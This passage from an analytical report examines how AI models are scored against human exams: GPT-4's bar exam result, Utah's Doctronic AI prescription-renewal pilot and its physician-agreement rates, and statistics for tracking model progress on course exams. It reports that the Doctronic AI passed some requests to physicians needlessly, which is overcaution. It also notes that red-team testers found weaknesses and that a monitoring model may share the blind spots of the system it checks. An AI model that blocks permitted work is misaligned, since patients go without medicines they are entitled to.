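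February examinees are a poor comparison group for GPT-4 because most of them have already failed the exam in July. In February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates in Illinois were retaking the exam. The median score was about 264 on the February chart, compared with 282 on the July chart. Martínez therefore compared GPT-4 with other groups, and the table gives its percentile in each.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
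|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates, Illinois | 90 | 95 | 69 |
| July candidates, Illinois | 68 | 86 | 48 |
| First-time candidates | 62 | 79 | 42 |
| Candidates who passed | 45 | 69 | 15 |

For the last two groups Martínez had no list of scores and had to estimate the distribution. He assumed that it was normal, took the mean for first-time candidates as 287.6, and worked out the spread from New York's pass mark and pass rate. His percentiles imply a standard deviation of about 35 points. GPT-4's distance above the mean is then

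(298 − 287.6) / 35 ≈ 0.30 standard deviations,

which puts it ahead of 62 percent of first-time candidates. About 31 percent of them score below 270 and fail. Among the remaining 69 percent, the share below GPT-4 is

(62 − 31) / 69 ≈ 45 percent.

(The paper's abstract gives 48 percent, which is the figure in Martínez's own conversion table for a score of 300.)

Changing the comparison group changes GPT-4's percentile but not whether it passed, because its score and the pass mark of 270 are the same in every row. An error in the score could change whether it passed. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice result in 50 runs of his own, with 75.6 percent correct, but he had serious doubts about the score on the written half. Official graders train on a rubric for each question and practise on 30 sample answers until their marks agree. Katz and colleagues reported no rubric and compared GPT-4's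 essays with good answers published by Maryland, whose marks only the state's board knows. Their graders also knew at first which essays were GPT-4's.

Even so, the pass is fairly safe. With 158 points from multiple choice, GPT-4 needed only 112 from the written half to reach the pass mark of 270, 28 fewer than it received. By Martínez's estimates, about 96 percent of first-time candidates score higher than that on the written half, so the rule would also pass a candidate who does well on multiple choice but can hardly write a legal essay. Changing the prompt did not affect the multiple-choice score enough to change the result. A bare prompt with no mention of the bar exam lowered it to about 150, and a prompt with worked examples raised it to about 164. At 150, the model would have needed 120 written points, which is still a very weak performance.

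### Skills that the examination leaves out

Even if the marking had been perfect, the result would still be weak evidence that GPT-4 could do a lawyer's work, because an exam that is valid for people may not be valid for a model.

Like the Angoff judges' picture of a beginner, the examination relies on certain skills usually going together in people. Someone who has learned enough law to pass can normally also follow a worried client's rambling story, remember it a week later, and recognise when a guess would be dangerous. Examiners can leave these abilities out of the test because nearly every person who passes has them. A model that passes may not have them, and its score is poor evidence of whether it does.

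Martínez also raises objections specific to the bar exam. Its questions test general legal principles instead of the law of any one state, and practising lawyers do not answer multiple-choice questions in their work. People sit the exam without books, whereas a model has absorbed so much text in training that it is in effect taking an open-book test. Another concern is that GPT-4 did best on the multiple-choice questions, the part least like legal work. On the part most like legal work, it did worse than five in six of the people who passed the exam.

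The best reply is that researchers can test the missing skills directly, and that AI systems now do well on such tests. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, in the journal *Science*, and Microsoft AI summarised it in *Building Medical Superintelligence*. The system and a group of generalist physicians had to question a simulated patient and order tests to find the facts that a typical examination question provides. Microsoft AI reported that on very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, MAI-DxO was right 83 percent of the time and the physicians, who had reference materials, 36 percent. On more typical emergency cases the figures were 80 and 47 percent.

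That is strong evidence that models can do more than answer questions someone else has neatly prepared. As with the bar exam, though, the comparison group matters. A generalist would normally refer a patient with a very puzzling illness to a specialist, so the emergency cases are the fairer comparison, and on those the lead is 33 percentage points rather than 47. At 80 percent accuracy, the system also gets one case in five wrong, and the harm depends on which illnesses it missed and what happened next.

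Doctronic, the company in Utah's pilot, had earlier compared its AI with doctors on real patients. According to its proposal to the state, the AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81 percent of 500 urgent-care video or phone appointments, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2 percent. These appointments are closer to ordinary practice than a set of famous puzzles, but the company's own staff took part in the study, and the AI and the clinician could agree and both be wrong.

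Neither study shows that examination scores predict performance at work. To show that, researchers would have to give many models both an examination and realistic cases, and see whether the models that did better on one also did better on the other. The studies do support testing models on the work itself. A regulator that has good results from realistic cases has little need of the examination score, and it should not accept the score as a substitute for those results.

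### Utah's terms for renewing prescriptions

Utah law allows the state to suspend licensing rules temporarily so that a company can try out an AI service. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) contains the terms for Doctronic. Despite its title, it is a contract that the parties signed in October 2025. The service opened in January 2026.

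The AI may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, and it can renew only medicines on an approved list of about 190. A patient first proves their identity and photographs the label or bottle, and the system looks for a more recent prescription in a national database. The system then asks why the patient takes the drug, whether it is working, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illness. If the answers fall outside its guidelines, it must pass the case to a physician. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician.

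The agreement reduces the amount of human review in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal decision, before the pharmacy receives it |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, after the fact |
| 3 | All later patients | 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month |

The agreement commits the AI to "clinical equivalency with traditional care pathways" and lists the rate of agreement with physicians among its benchmarks, but it sets no pass mark. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) adds only that the system must show consistent safety before it can leave the first phase. In the terms used for human examinations, Utah has a performance standard but no passing score. There is a case for leaving the number out at the start of a pilot, when nobody knows how often two physicians would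 agree on the same renewals. But if officials choose the number after seeing the results, they can easily choose one the system has already reached.

The state's doctors had other objections besides the missing number. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had heard of the agreement only after it was made, and 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot. The American College of Physicians (ACP) wrote to the board's chair that a refill request may be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. The state refused to suspend the pilot, saying that a physician was still reviewing every refill. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported that experts who accept AI prescribing in principle want it to meet standards as rigorous as those for human doctors.

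The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) considered whether Doctronic should have to obtain a patient's full medical record before renewing a prescription. It noted that many human renewals happen without one. Most states let pharmacists give an emergency refill based on past dispensing alone, telehealth doctors often have no earlier records, and in busy clinics a covering doctor may approve a queue of requests with little individual review. Requiring the full record would therefore hold the AI to a higher standard than several existing services.

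The February problem arises here too, because a system can look good or bad depending on whether it is compared with a hurried doctor clearing a queue or with one who knows the patient and has the latest blood tests. The memo concedes much of this. An emergency doctor without records can still examine the patient, and old records help most with long-term illness. The office nevertheless recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or book a free telehealth appointment, without requiring either.

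The memo proposed stricter rules for particular drugs. It would remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from the list. For the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban and the anti-clotting drug clopidogrel, it would require questions about bleeding before every refill, a physician's visit at about day 90, and current laboratory results on file. For the diuretic chlorthalidone, it would require a blood test within 30 days of the first refill. The memo also described the approved list as excluding drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, which is hard to reconcile with these proposals. But setting separate conditions for separate risks is sensible, because good performance on antihistamines then cannot make up for a mistake with a blood thinner.

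### How often physicians agreed with the AI

Utah published results from the first five months, which TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* summarised. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. It passed the other 28 percent to a physician, who considered that appropriate in 69 percent of them and overcautious in the rest. If those rates hold for all requests, 100 of them would divide roughly like this:

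| AI's decision | Physician agreed | Physician did not agree | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renew | 66 | 6 | 72 |
| Pass to a physician | 19 | 9 | 28 |
| **Total** | **85** | **15** | **100** |

Overall agreement is therefore about 85 percent, but that figure combines two kinds of disagreement. The nine overcautious referrals wasted time and perhaps caused a few missed doses. The six disputed renewals could harm patients, although the physicians in those cases had asked for more information, such as a laboratory result, and had not necessarily concluded that the drug was wrong. The 91 percent figure is also well below the 99.2 percent agreement on treatment in Doctronic's earlier study. The tasks are different, so the gap doesn't show a decline, but the earlier result would have been a poor forecast of the later one.

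Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported a higher figure of 97 percent, which counts renewals that either the first or a second physician found appropriate. The second physician reviewed the cases in which the first had wanted more information, and usually agreed with the AI. This can only raise the rate of agreement, because nobody reviewed again the renewals that the first physician had approved. If second reviewers had objected to 9 percent of those as well, both physicians would have approved only about 83 percent of the AI's recommendations.

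The fairest benchmark is how often physicians agree with one another. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides that state officials prepared for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other. That would be impressive if it holds up, and it suggests what a numerical pass mark could look like, but the slides do not give the rates. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, and they judged each renewal from the information that the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a new symptom, the reviewer might approve the renewal without knowing about it. The state has begun an independent evaluation, which could catch such omissions if its physicians interview some of the patients themselves.

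Agreement rates also do not show how serious the errors were. The state's status page, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, is more informative about this. About three months into the pilot, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated each disagreement on a published scale of medical risk, and none was worse than "minor-to-moderate". Outside testers who deliberately tried to misuse the system found weaknesses, though the office thought the safeguards protected ordinary users. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits to patients.

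After seven months, the pilot was still in its first phase, and Fierce Healthcare described the sample as small. Utah has expanded the experiment anyway. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists four such pilots as of October 2026. Legion Health runs one that renews psychiatric medicines. The Utah Department of Commerce says this pilot must hand a patient to a human clinician at any sign of suicidality, mania or pregnancy.

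### Language models as judges of the pass mark

If Utah does want a numerical pass mark, somebody has to choose it, and panels of trained experts are slow and expensive. *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education* (Kassab, 2026) tested whether language models could do the judging. Ten faculty members and five models each used the Angoff method to rate every question in a 120-question multiple-choice examination for second-year medical students in the United Arab Emirates. The models received much the same material as the faculty, including the correct answers and the students' past grades.

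| | Ten faculty judges | Five models |
|---|---|---|
| Average cut score | 69.13% | 68.94% |
| Lowest and highest judge | 59.23%, 81.21% | 66.18%, 72.15% |
| Estimated error of the panel's cut score | 2.33 points | 1.28 points |
| Correlation with the questions' actual difficulty | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Students who passed, after an allowance for measurement error | 52 of 73 | 52 of 73 |

The two averages are very close. Kassab also reports that both panels passed and failed the same students, but this is not further evidence that they agreed, because no student could have scored between the two cut scores. After the allowance, these were 64.67 and 64.48 percent, or 77.6 and 77.4 out of 120 questions.

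The model panel's smaller error may overstate its precision, because the calculation treats the judges as independent. Five models trained on much of the same text may agree because they share the same mistakes. Kassab acknowledges this, and also that the past grades may have pulled both panels towards the same answer. The models also differed in how they treated the minimally competent student. DeepSeek looked for students whose grades were near the pass threshold, while MedGemma, a medical model from Google, mostly rated the difficulty of the question without considering the student. Each model made only one set of estimates, so nobody knows how much its cut score would change on a second attempt.

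The study set a pass mark for people. Using the same method to set one for models would be circular, because the judges would share the blind spots of the candidates. A simple example with invented numbers shows how that could matter. A test of ten one-point cases has five that depend on recall and five that depend on noticing what the patient hasn't mentioned. The model judges expect a minimally competent candidate to get 90 percent of the recall cases and only 30 percent of the others, which they themselves find hard. Their cut score is

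5 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.3 = 6.0.

Experienced doctors regard noticing an omission as basic. They expect 70 percent on recall and 80 percent on the others, so their cut score is

5 × 0.7 + 5 × 0.8 = 7.5.

A model that gets 98 percent of the recall cases and 25 percent of the other cases right scores about 6.2 on average. It passes the standard that models set but fails the one that doctors set. Its weakness on the cases that don't test recall is the reason for both results.

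Human judges only partly solve the problem, because they have no experience of a "minimally competent model" to picture. They can instead ask what error rate patients should have to accept, which doesn't require imagining the candidate. Models could still rate the cases separately, so that the panel can review those where its ratings differ from the models'. The final mark needs a check that does not come from a model, such as patients' later outcomes. Everyday monitoring calls for the same caution. Doctronic's agreement with Utah provides for a language model to review every patient conversation, but that model may miss the same things as the system it is checking.

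### What a minimal standard for a model needs

A newly licensed doctor may legally do many things that the examination never tested, because the public relies on training and professional judgment to keep doctors within their competence. A standard for a model should cover only the tasks and conditions that have been tested. For prescription renewals, it should name the drugs, the kinds of patient, the records available and the cases that the system must hand over. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, has called for a licensing framework for AI, and Utah's slides include a tentative proposal for one with a "digital residency" under state monitoring. A residency could widen the scope gradually, with new evidence for each group of drugs.

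The comparison group must be chosen before the results come in, or the people running the test can pick whichever group makes the system look best. For renewals, a good choice would be physicians who handle the same requests independently and can question the patient themselves. Other physicians could then mark both sets of decisions without knowing which came from the AI. The bar exam graders were not blinded in this way at first, and Utah's reviewers knew they were checking a machine.

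Errors need separate limits according to the harm they could do. Suppose two systems each agree with physicians 97 percent of the time, but one sometimes asks for an unnecessary blood test and the other sometimes renews a blood thinner for a patient who is bleeding. Average agreement doesn't distinguish between them, so the standard should set a very low limit for dangerous renewals and a looser one for needless referrals, and require a system to meet both. Needless referrals still need a limit because patients who can't get their medicine also come to harm. Utah's memo cites an estimate that links about 125,000 American deaths a year to patients not taking their medicines as prescribed.

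Checking a strict limit on dangerous errors requires many cases. If physicians found no such errors among the first 250 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. If they found none among all 1,250 patients in the first two phases, the upper limit would be about 0.24 percent. To show that fewer than one renewal in 1,000 is dangerous, the company would need about 3,000 cases in a row without a dangerous error. It could reach that number sooner by adding simulated patients with rare but serious complications.

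A system should also give the same safe answer each time it is given the same case. Martínez found that temperature made no significant difference to GPT-4's overall accuracy, but two runs with the same score can get different questions wrong. If a system is right 95 percent of the time and always fails on the same cases, testers can find those cases and exclude them. But if it has an independent 5 percent chance of failing on any case in each run, it will get only 77 percent of cases (0.95⁵) right in all five of five runs. Testers should therefore run each case several times, varying the wording of the patient's answers, and report how many cases were handled safely every time.

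All of these results come from one version of the system. Versions are easy to mix up, as in Kassab's paper, which lists one of its judges as GPT-5.4 in the methods and GPT-5.2 in the results. The consequences could be worse with a system that treats patients. Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy at Stanford, has warned that once a health service adopts an AI tool, the vendor may be able to change it substantially without the same scrutiny. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz has said that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, in response to the finding that many referrals were overcautious. That may well be an improvement, but it moves the system towards the more dangerous error of approving renewals it should have referred, and physicians' approval of the old version does not cover the new one. Nothing in the agreement's three phases restarts the count of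 250 patients after such a change. A workable rule would be to keep a private set of test cases, run every new version on all of them before release, and return to full physician review whenever the rate of dangerous renewals rises or the company widens the scope.

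## Using a small course examination as a repeated measurement

A university lecturer, like a regulator, can keep a private set of test cases and run every new model on it. The lecturer already has most of the materials: an old examination paper, a marking scheme and a record of how students did. A course examination is short, so a single result provides little information, but the lecturer can easily repeat the test each time a company releases a model.

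### The ACL2s and Illinois tests

Northeastern University in Boston teaches first-year students to reason about programs in a course called Logic and Computation. The students use ACL2s, a theorem prover, which is software that checks mathematical proofs. In May 2025 Zeke Medley and Panagiotis Manolios reported in *LLMs Take Logic & Computation* (2025) how three AI models did on two of the course's exams and one homework. They gave each model the textbook along with the questions and let it revise an answer when ACL2s returned an error. These are the scores on the second exam:

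| | Score out of 80 | Percent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 65.5 | 81.9 |
| Gemini | 67.5 | 84.4 |
| ChatGPT | 51 | 63.8 |
| Student mean | 70.5 | 88.1 |

The 2025 ACL2 Workshop abstract describes the models as close to the mean student on exams, which is fair for Claude and Gemini but overstates ChatGPT's performance. All three did poorly on the homework, which asked for proofs that a function always finishes. The usual proof uses a "measure", a quantity that shrinks every time the function calls itself and cannot shrink forever. ACL2s can check a proposed measure, so that part of the marking needs little human judgment.

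Claude at first could not solve one of the homework problems. Two weeks later it solved the problem after seeing ACL2s's error messages, and a week after that it succeeded on the first attempt. Medley and Manolios did not know whether the model had improved or the chatbot was drawing on their earlier conversations. Anyone who repeats a test needs a way to rule out the second explanation.

For *The Lazy Student's Dream*, Puthumanaillam, Bretl and Ornik gave the free version of ChatGPT 115 pieces of work covering a whole third-year course on aerospace control systems at the University of Illinois in autumn 2024. They imitated a student who wants to do as little as possible. They tried screenshots of the questions, then the same questions in simplified notation, and then questions with the relevant lecture notes, which worked best. They ran each question three times and submitted the first complete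 answer with only formatting changes. Software marked the homework and part of the final exam, while the midterms and the rest of the final required written solutions and allowed partial credit.

| | ChatGPT with lecture notes | Class average |
|---|---|---|
| Homework | 90.38% | 91.44% |
| Exams | 89.72% | 84.81% |
| Projects | 64.34% | 80.99% |
| **Overall** | **82.24%** | **84.99%** |

Both overall scores earn a B. They exactly equal the weighted average of the other rows if homework counts for 20 percent, exams for 50 and projects for 30. The course therefore has a compensatory grading rule, and ChatGPT's exam results made up for its weak projects, which involved programming, data analysis and a technical report.

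### Reruns with newer models

Neither team appears to have published a rerun of its test on newer models. The closest study is *Feedback & Synthesis in LLM-Assisted Termination Proofs* (Medley and Manolios, 2026), which asked two open-weight models to prove that each of 42 functions finishes. The functions came from the Northeastern course and past competitions. The better model, gpt-oss-120b, solved 70 percent of the course problems, compared with 65 percent for ACL2s's automatic analysis. These figures do not continue the 2025 homework results, because the models, the selection of problems and the feedback all changed.

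Other teachers have repeated their tests properly. In *Thrilled by Your Progress!* (2023), successive GPT models attempted 599 exercises from three Python courses. The original GPT-3 failed completely, while GPT-4 passed all three courses. *The Robots are Here* (2023) repeated an earlier study in which Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, scored as well as a top-quarter student on a programming exam. GPT-4's score would have placed it among the best in the class.

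A more recent paper, *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses* (2026), tested models on questions that students had asked in an introductory programming course. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored at least 3 out of 5 on 58.8 percent of its answers, and Gemini 3 Flash did so on 82.35 percent. The researchers turned off extended reasoning for every model, which kept the conditions equal but probably understated the quality of the answers a student would get with ordinary settings.

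Differences this large are easy to see, but a lecturer who tests every release will more often find small ones and have to decide whether they are real.

### The error in one score and in a trend

Suppose a test has 20 questions, each right or wrong, and a model gets 10 of them right. The *standard error* of a proportion p from n questions is

SE = √[p(1 − p) / n] = √[0.5 × 0.5 / 20] ≈ 0.112,

or about 11 percentage points. This is the typical distance between the model's score and the score it would get on an unlimited supply of similar questions.

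The difference between two such scores has a standard error √2 times as large, about 16 points. By the usual 95 percent criterion, two releases would have to differ by about 31 points, or more than six questions, before the lecturer could rule out chance. If each release is really 6 points better than the one before, or little more than one question, the newer model would still score lower than its predecessor about three times in ten.

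A gap as small as the one in the Northeastern result is weak evidence that one model is better than another. Claude and Gemini were 2.5 percentage points apart. Even if the exam had consisted of 80 separate one-point questions, the standard error of that gap would have been about 6 points.

A trend over several releases is easier to detect because every score contributes to it. Number six equally spaced releases from 1 to 6 and fit a straight line to their scores. The standard error of the slope is the error of one score divided by the square root of Σ(x − x̄)², which measures how widely the releases are spread:

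Σ(x − x̄)² = 2 × (2.5² + 1.5² + 0.5²) = 17.5

SE of slope = 11.2 / √17.5 ≈ 2.7 points per release.

A measured rise of 6 points per release is therefore 2.2 standard errors from zero, with a 95 percent interval from about 1 to 11 points, so the trend is only just detectable. If the true rise is 6 points, the lecturer has about a 60 percent chance of getting a 95 percent interval that excludes zero. A lecturer who estimates the error from the scatter of the six scores, instead of from the formula, needs a wider interval, because six scores are too few to estimate it precisely.

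The figure of 2.7 assumes that the errors in the six scores are independent, as if each release had answered a fresh draw of 20 questions. On a fixed paper they are not. An unusually easy paper raises all six scores, which lifts the line without changing its slope, so the figure can be too cautious. It can also be too small. Releases from one company share much of their training, and if three in a row happen to be good at a topic that fills a quarter of the paper, their errors go in the same direction. (Extending the line to future releases needs further assumptions about the shape of the curve.)

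Questions can also depend on one another. If four parts of a question rest on the same diagram, a model that misreads the diagram may get all four wrong, so the examination has fewer independent questions than it appears to. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Solomon Messing that standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40 to 60 percent too small.

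### Why the usual interval fails on a short test

Most textbooks give the 95 percent interval as the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. This formula relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve, but twenty results are not many. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small evaluations in which they knew each model's true accuracy. With 100 questions, the 95 percent intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5 percent of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often.

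The failure is most obvious near the top of the scale. A model that gets all 20 questions right has a standard error of zero by the formula, which would mean that the lecturer could be certain of its perfection. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

| Questions right out of 20 | Usual interval | Wilson interval |
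|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28 to 72% | 30 to 70% |
| 19 | 85 to 105% | 76 to 99% |
| 20 | 100 to 100% | 84 to 100% |

The choice hardly matters for a score of 10, so the slope calculation is reasonable for models in the middle of the scale. But it matters a great deal for a score of 19 or 20, where the wrong choice might lead a lecturer to conclude that a model has mastered material on which it would still get one question in six wrong.

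### Repeated runs and paired comparison

A model can answer the same question differently each time. In *Using Large Language Models for Solving Thermodynamic Problems* (2025), researchers at a thermodynamics laboratory in Kaiserslautern report that OpenAI's o1-preview scored 0.5, 4.5 and 3 out of 4.5 on three attempts at the same problem. At Illinois, running each question three times made little difference to the marks. The lecturer has to run the test more than once to find out how much the marks vary.

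*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates two sources of error. *Prediction noise* comes from a model giving different answers to the same question. *Data noise* comes from the choice of questions, since another equally good exam would have contained some easier and some harder ones. Averaging over several runs reduces prediction noise but not data noise.

Take a model that has a 90 percent chance on ten of the questions and a 10 percent chance on the other ten. Its expected score is 50 percent. The variance from changing answers is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 per question, and the variance between questions is 0.4² = 0.16. Together they make the 0.25 used earlier. Dividing by the number of answers or questions and taking square roots gives the errors in percentage points:

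| Runs per question | Prediction noise | Data noise | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7 | 8.9 | 11.2 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 8.9 | 9.4 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 8.9 | 9.2 |

When two models answer the same paper, much of the data noise cancels, because a question that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. The lecturer should therefore compare the models question by question, which is called *paired comparison*. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that two models scoring near 50 percent must differ by about 11 points to be told apart if the analyst ignores the pairing and uses one run. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing with many runs reduces it to between 2 and 4.

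Pairing alone helps little with 20 questions. With one run per model, a newer model that loses no questions would still have to gain at least six for an exact test to give a p-value below 0.05 (2 × 0.5⁶ ≈ 0.03).

Several runs make pairing much more useful. Suppose each model answers every question five times. On 12 questions the two do equally well, on six the newer model is right two more times out of five, and on two it is right one time fewer. The average change is

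(6 × 0.4 − 2 × 0.2) / 20 = 0.10,

or 10 points. The 20 changes have a standard deviation of 21 points, so the standard error of their average is 21 / √20 ≈ 4.7 points. Had the two models answered different papers, the error would have been about 13 points. The paired interval runs from just above zero to about 20, so the newer model is probably better, though by how much remains uncertain. Bowyer and colleagues found that even paired versions of the usual interval were too narrow on small tests, and they provide free software for a Bayesian alternative.

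### Why repetition does not widen the test

With five runs per question in the same example, the slope over six releases has an error of only 3.0 / √17.5 ≈ 0.7 points, counting prediction noise alone. A rise of 6 points per release would be unmistakable, but the lecturer's 600 answers would still cover only 20 questions. If five of those questions are on a topic that developers happened to work on, the examination will overstate progress in the subject.

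Wang makes the same point about graphs of a model's score during training. The model answers the same questions at every step, so a smooth curve contains no information about data noise, however many points it has.

The problem is greater when the lecturer wants to draw conclusions about a profession. At Illinois, ChatGPT scored nearly 90 percent on the exams but 64 percent on the projects, which are closer to an engineer's work. Repeating the exams or adding more questions of the same kind would have made the exam score more precise, but only a different kind of task could have revealed the weakness on projects.

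Teachers with a large question bank can at least solve the narrower problem. *The Impact of Language Models on Academic Evaluation* (Bonacorsi, 2026) describes a comparison of students and language models on an archive of multiple-choice questions from two University of Bologna courses, where exams are drawn at random from the archive. A teacher with such an archive can test each model release on both the fixed questions and a new random draw. The fixed questions measure change precisely, and the random draw shows whether that change extends to the rest of the syllabus.

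### Keeping the marking constant

A trend also depends on the marker. A marker who knows which script came from the newest model may expect more of it or look harder for mistakes. In *ChatGPT Participates in a Computer Science Exam* (2023), markers graded ChatGPT's answers blind, mixed in with those of about 200 students. In a later test, GPT-4 earned about 17 percent more points than ChatGPT and matched the average student.

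Blind marking doesn't stop a marker from becoming stricter over two years. Mixing some old answers in with the new ones each time can show whether they still get the same marks. A second marker helps too. In *Can ChatGPT Pass a Theory of Computing Course?* (Golesteanu, Vowinkel and Dougherty, 2024), a study at the US military academy at West Point, two of the researchers marked GPT-4's answers, and the third, who had taught the course eight times, checked them.

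Using a language model as the marker saves time but can distort the trend. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models mark 2,377 student essays. In all five comparisons between an earlier and a later version of a model, the later version was measurably stricter or more lenient, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. That is 13 percent of the scale, or two releases' worth of progress in the example above. Marking the same 20 essays with both versions was enough to detect four of the five shifts. Having a model mark the same essay repeatedly made its marks more consistent but no more accurate.

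The shift can be much larger when the marker gives a verdict instead of a score. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) compared reviews of the same academic conference submissions by earlier and later versions of Claude Opus and Gemini. In the main test, the share of papers the models would accept fell by 52 and 53 percentage points from the earlier versions to the later ones. A lecturer therefore has to keep the old version of the marking model for as long as the company offers it, or re-mark the earlier answers after upgrading.

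### Anchor items and item response theory

Some questions eventually have to be replaced because they have leaked or every model gets them right. *Anchor items* are questions that stay unchanged from one version of a test to the next so that scores remain comparable. If a model does better overall on the new version but no better on the anchors, the new questions are probably easier than the ones they replaced.

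A second kind of link is possible with models, though it is much harder to arrange with people. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) points out that the same test takers can serve as the anchor, since a model doesn't get tired or remember the last sitting. Suppose the previous model scored 80 percent on the old exam. The lecturer replaces ten easy questions with hard ones, runs the previous model again, and it scores 60 percent. The next release then scores 68 percent on the new exam. This is a gain of 8 points over the previous model on the same questions, although a graph of the raw scores would show a fall from 80 to 68.

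Those 8 points are not worth the same everywhere on the scale, and *item response theory* explains why. It is a family of statistical models that estimate the ability of each test taker and the difficulty of each question together. The simplest is the Rasch model, which *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) states as

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)),

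where θ is the ability of the test taker and b the difficulty of the question. When the two are equal, the chance of a correct answer is 50 percent. If ability then rises in three equal steps of one unit, the chance goes to 73, 88 and 95 percent. The first step adds 23 points and the last only 7, so a trend can flatten near the top while the models go on improving at the same rate. In the example of the replaced questions, the improvement from 60 to 68 percent would have raised the score on the old paper from 80 to only about 85, if all the questions on each paper were equally difficult.

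According to *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), a question is most informative when an AI model is about equally likely to pass or fail it. In the Rasch model, the information from a question is P(1 − P), where P is the chance of a correct answer. This is 0.25 when P is 50 percent and about 0.05 when P is 95 percent, so the lecturer needs about five questions that the AI model gets right 95 percent of the time to learn as much as from one that it gets right half the time.

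A lecturer should borrow these ideas without fitting the item response theory model, because half a dozen releases are far too few to estimate the difficulty of each question. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) cites a warning that the estimates are poor even with 30 test takers. Students could make up the number of test takers, but a question that is hard for students may be easy for a language model. Wang adds that a few questions cannot give a reliable signal when answers vary a great deal from run to run, and cites two studies in which item response theory worked badly for language models. The method also assumes that answers to different questions are independent once ability is known, which is more doubtful for some AI benchmarks, according to *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026).

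Checking individual questions is still worthwhile. If stronger models keep failing a question that weaker ones pass, the lecturer should look for a mistake in the answer key. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) discusses statistical versions of this check and notes that a question can stand out only because it tests a different skill, so a person has to read it before deleting it.

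### Leaked questions, changed setups and the ceiling

Puthumanaillam and colleagues put their examination papers, projects and sample responses on a public website. This helps others check the work, but newer models may have trained on the material, so a higher score on a rerun could come from memorization. Golesteanu and colleagues suspected this effect in 2024 because GPT-4 did well on questions nearly identical to ones posted online and very poorly on others.

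The remedy is to keep the anchors private and write a variant of each one. A good variant looks familiar but requires new reasoning. One true-or-false question at West Point asked whether a formal language was "context-free". Changing the wording to "deterministic context-free" changes the correct answer from true to false, for a completely different reason. *EngiBench* (2025) includes several rewritten versions of each engineering problem, including one that supplies the formulas and one that reduces the problem to its mathematics, so a tester can distinguish missing knowledge from bad reasoning.

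A lower score on the variants does not prove that a model memorised the originals, because the variants may be harder. Medley and Manolios made new problems by joining two functions into one. If a model can handle each function 70 percent of the time, it should solve the combined problem only 49 percent of the time (0.7²), even if it splits the problem perfectly. The lecturer can allow for this by also testing a model that predates the leak. If the older model scores 50 percent on both versions and a new one scores 80 percent on the originals and 60 percent on the variants, the new model's 20-point gap probably comes from the leak.

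A change to the test setup or the marking can break a trend, as it did when SysMoBench's developers changed their measure of conformance. At West Point, a second chance with a hint raised GPT-4's average over three exams from 82 to 90 percent. *Model or Scaffold?* cites a study of coding tasks in which one model's score varied by up to 30 percentage points depending on its "scaffold", the software that gives it tools and manages its attempts.

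To avoid this, the lecturer can save the whole setup as a script and reuse it unchanged. If a change is unavoidable, running one model under both setups shows how much of the difference in scores comes from the setup. Companies can also change a hosted model without changing its name. This may have happened to Medley and Manolios, who used open-weight models for their second study partly for this reason. An open-weight model on the lecturer's own computer is a good control because its weights never change. If its score moves by more than its usual variation between runs, something is wrong with the test.

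In 2024 researchers gave GPT-4o a Dutch school-leaving examination in mathematics with 19 questions and 76 points. It scored 66, while the average student scored about 41. OpenAI's next model, o1-preview, got a nearly perfect score, according to *System 2 thinking in OpenAI's o1-preview model* (2024), which left almost no room to measure improvement in later models. The same can happen with a university examination that students find very hard. *Superstudent intelligence in thermodynamics* (Loubet, Zittlau and colleagues, 2025), from the Kaiserslautern laboratory, reports that in spring 2025 OpenAI's o3 outscored all 90 students on a thermodynamics exam that 58 percent of them failed.

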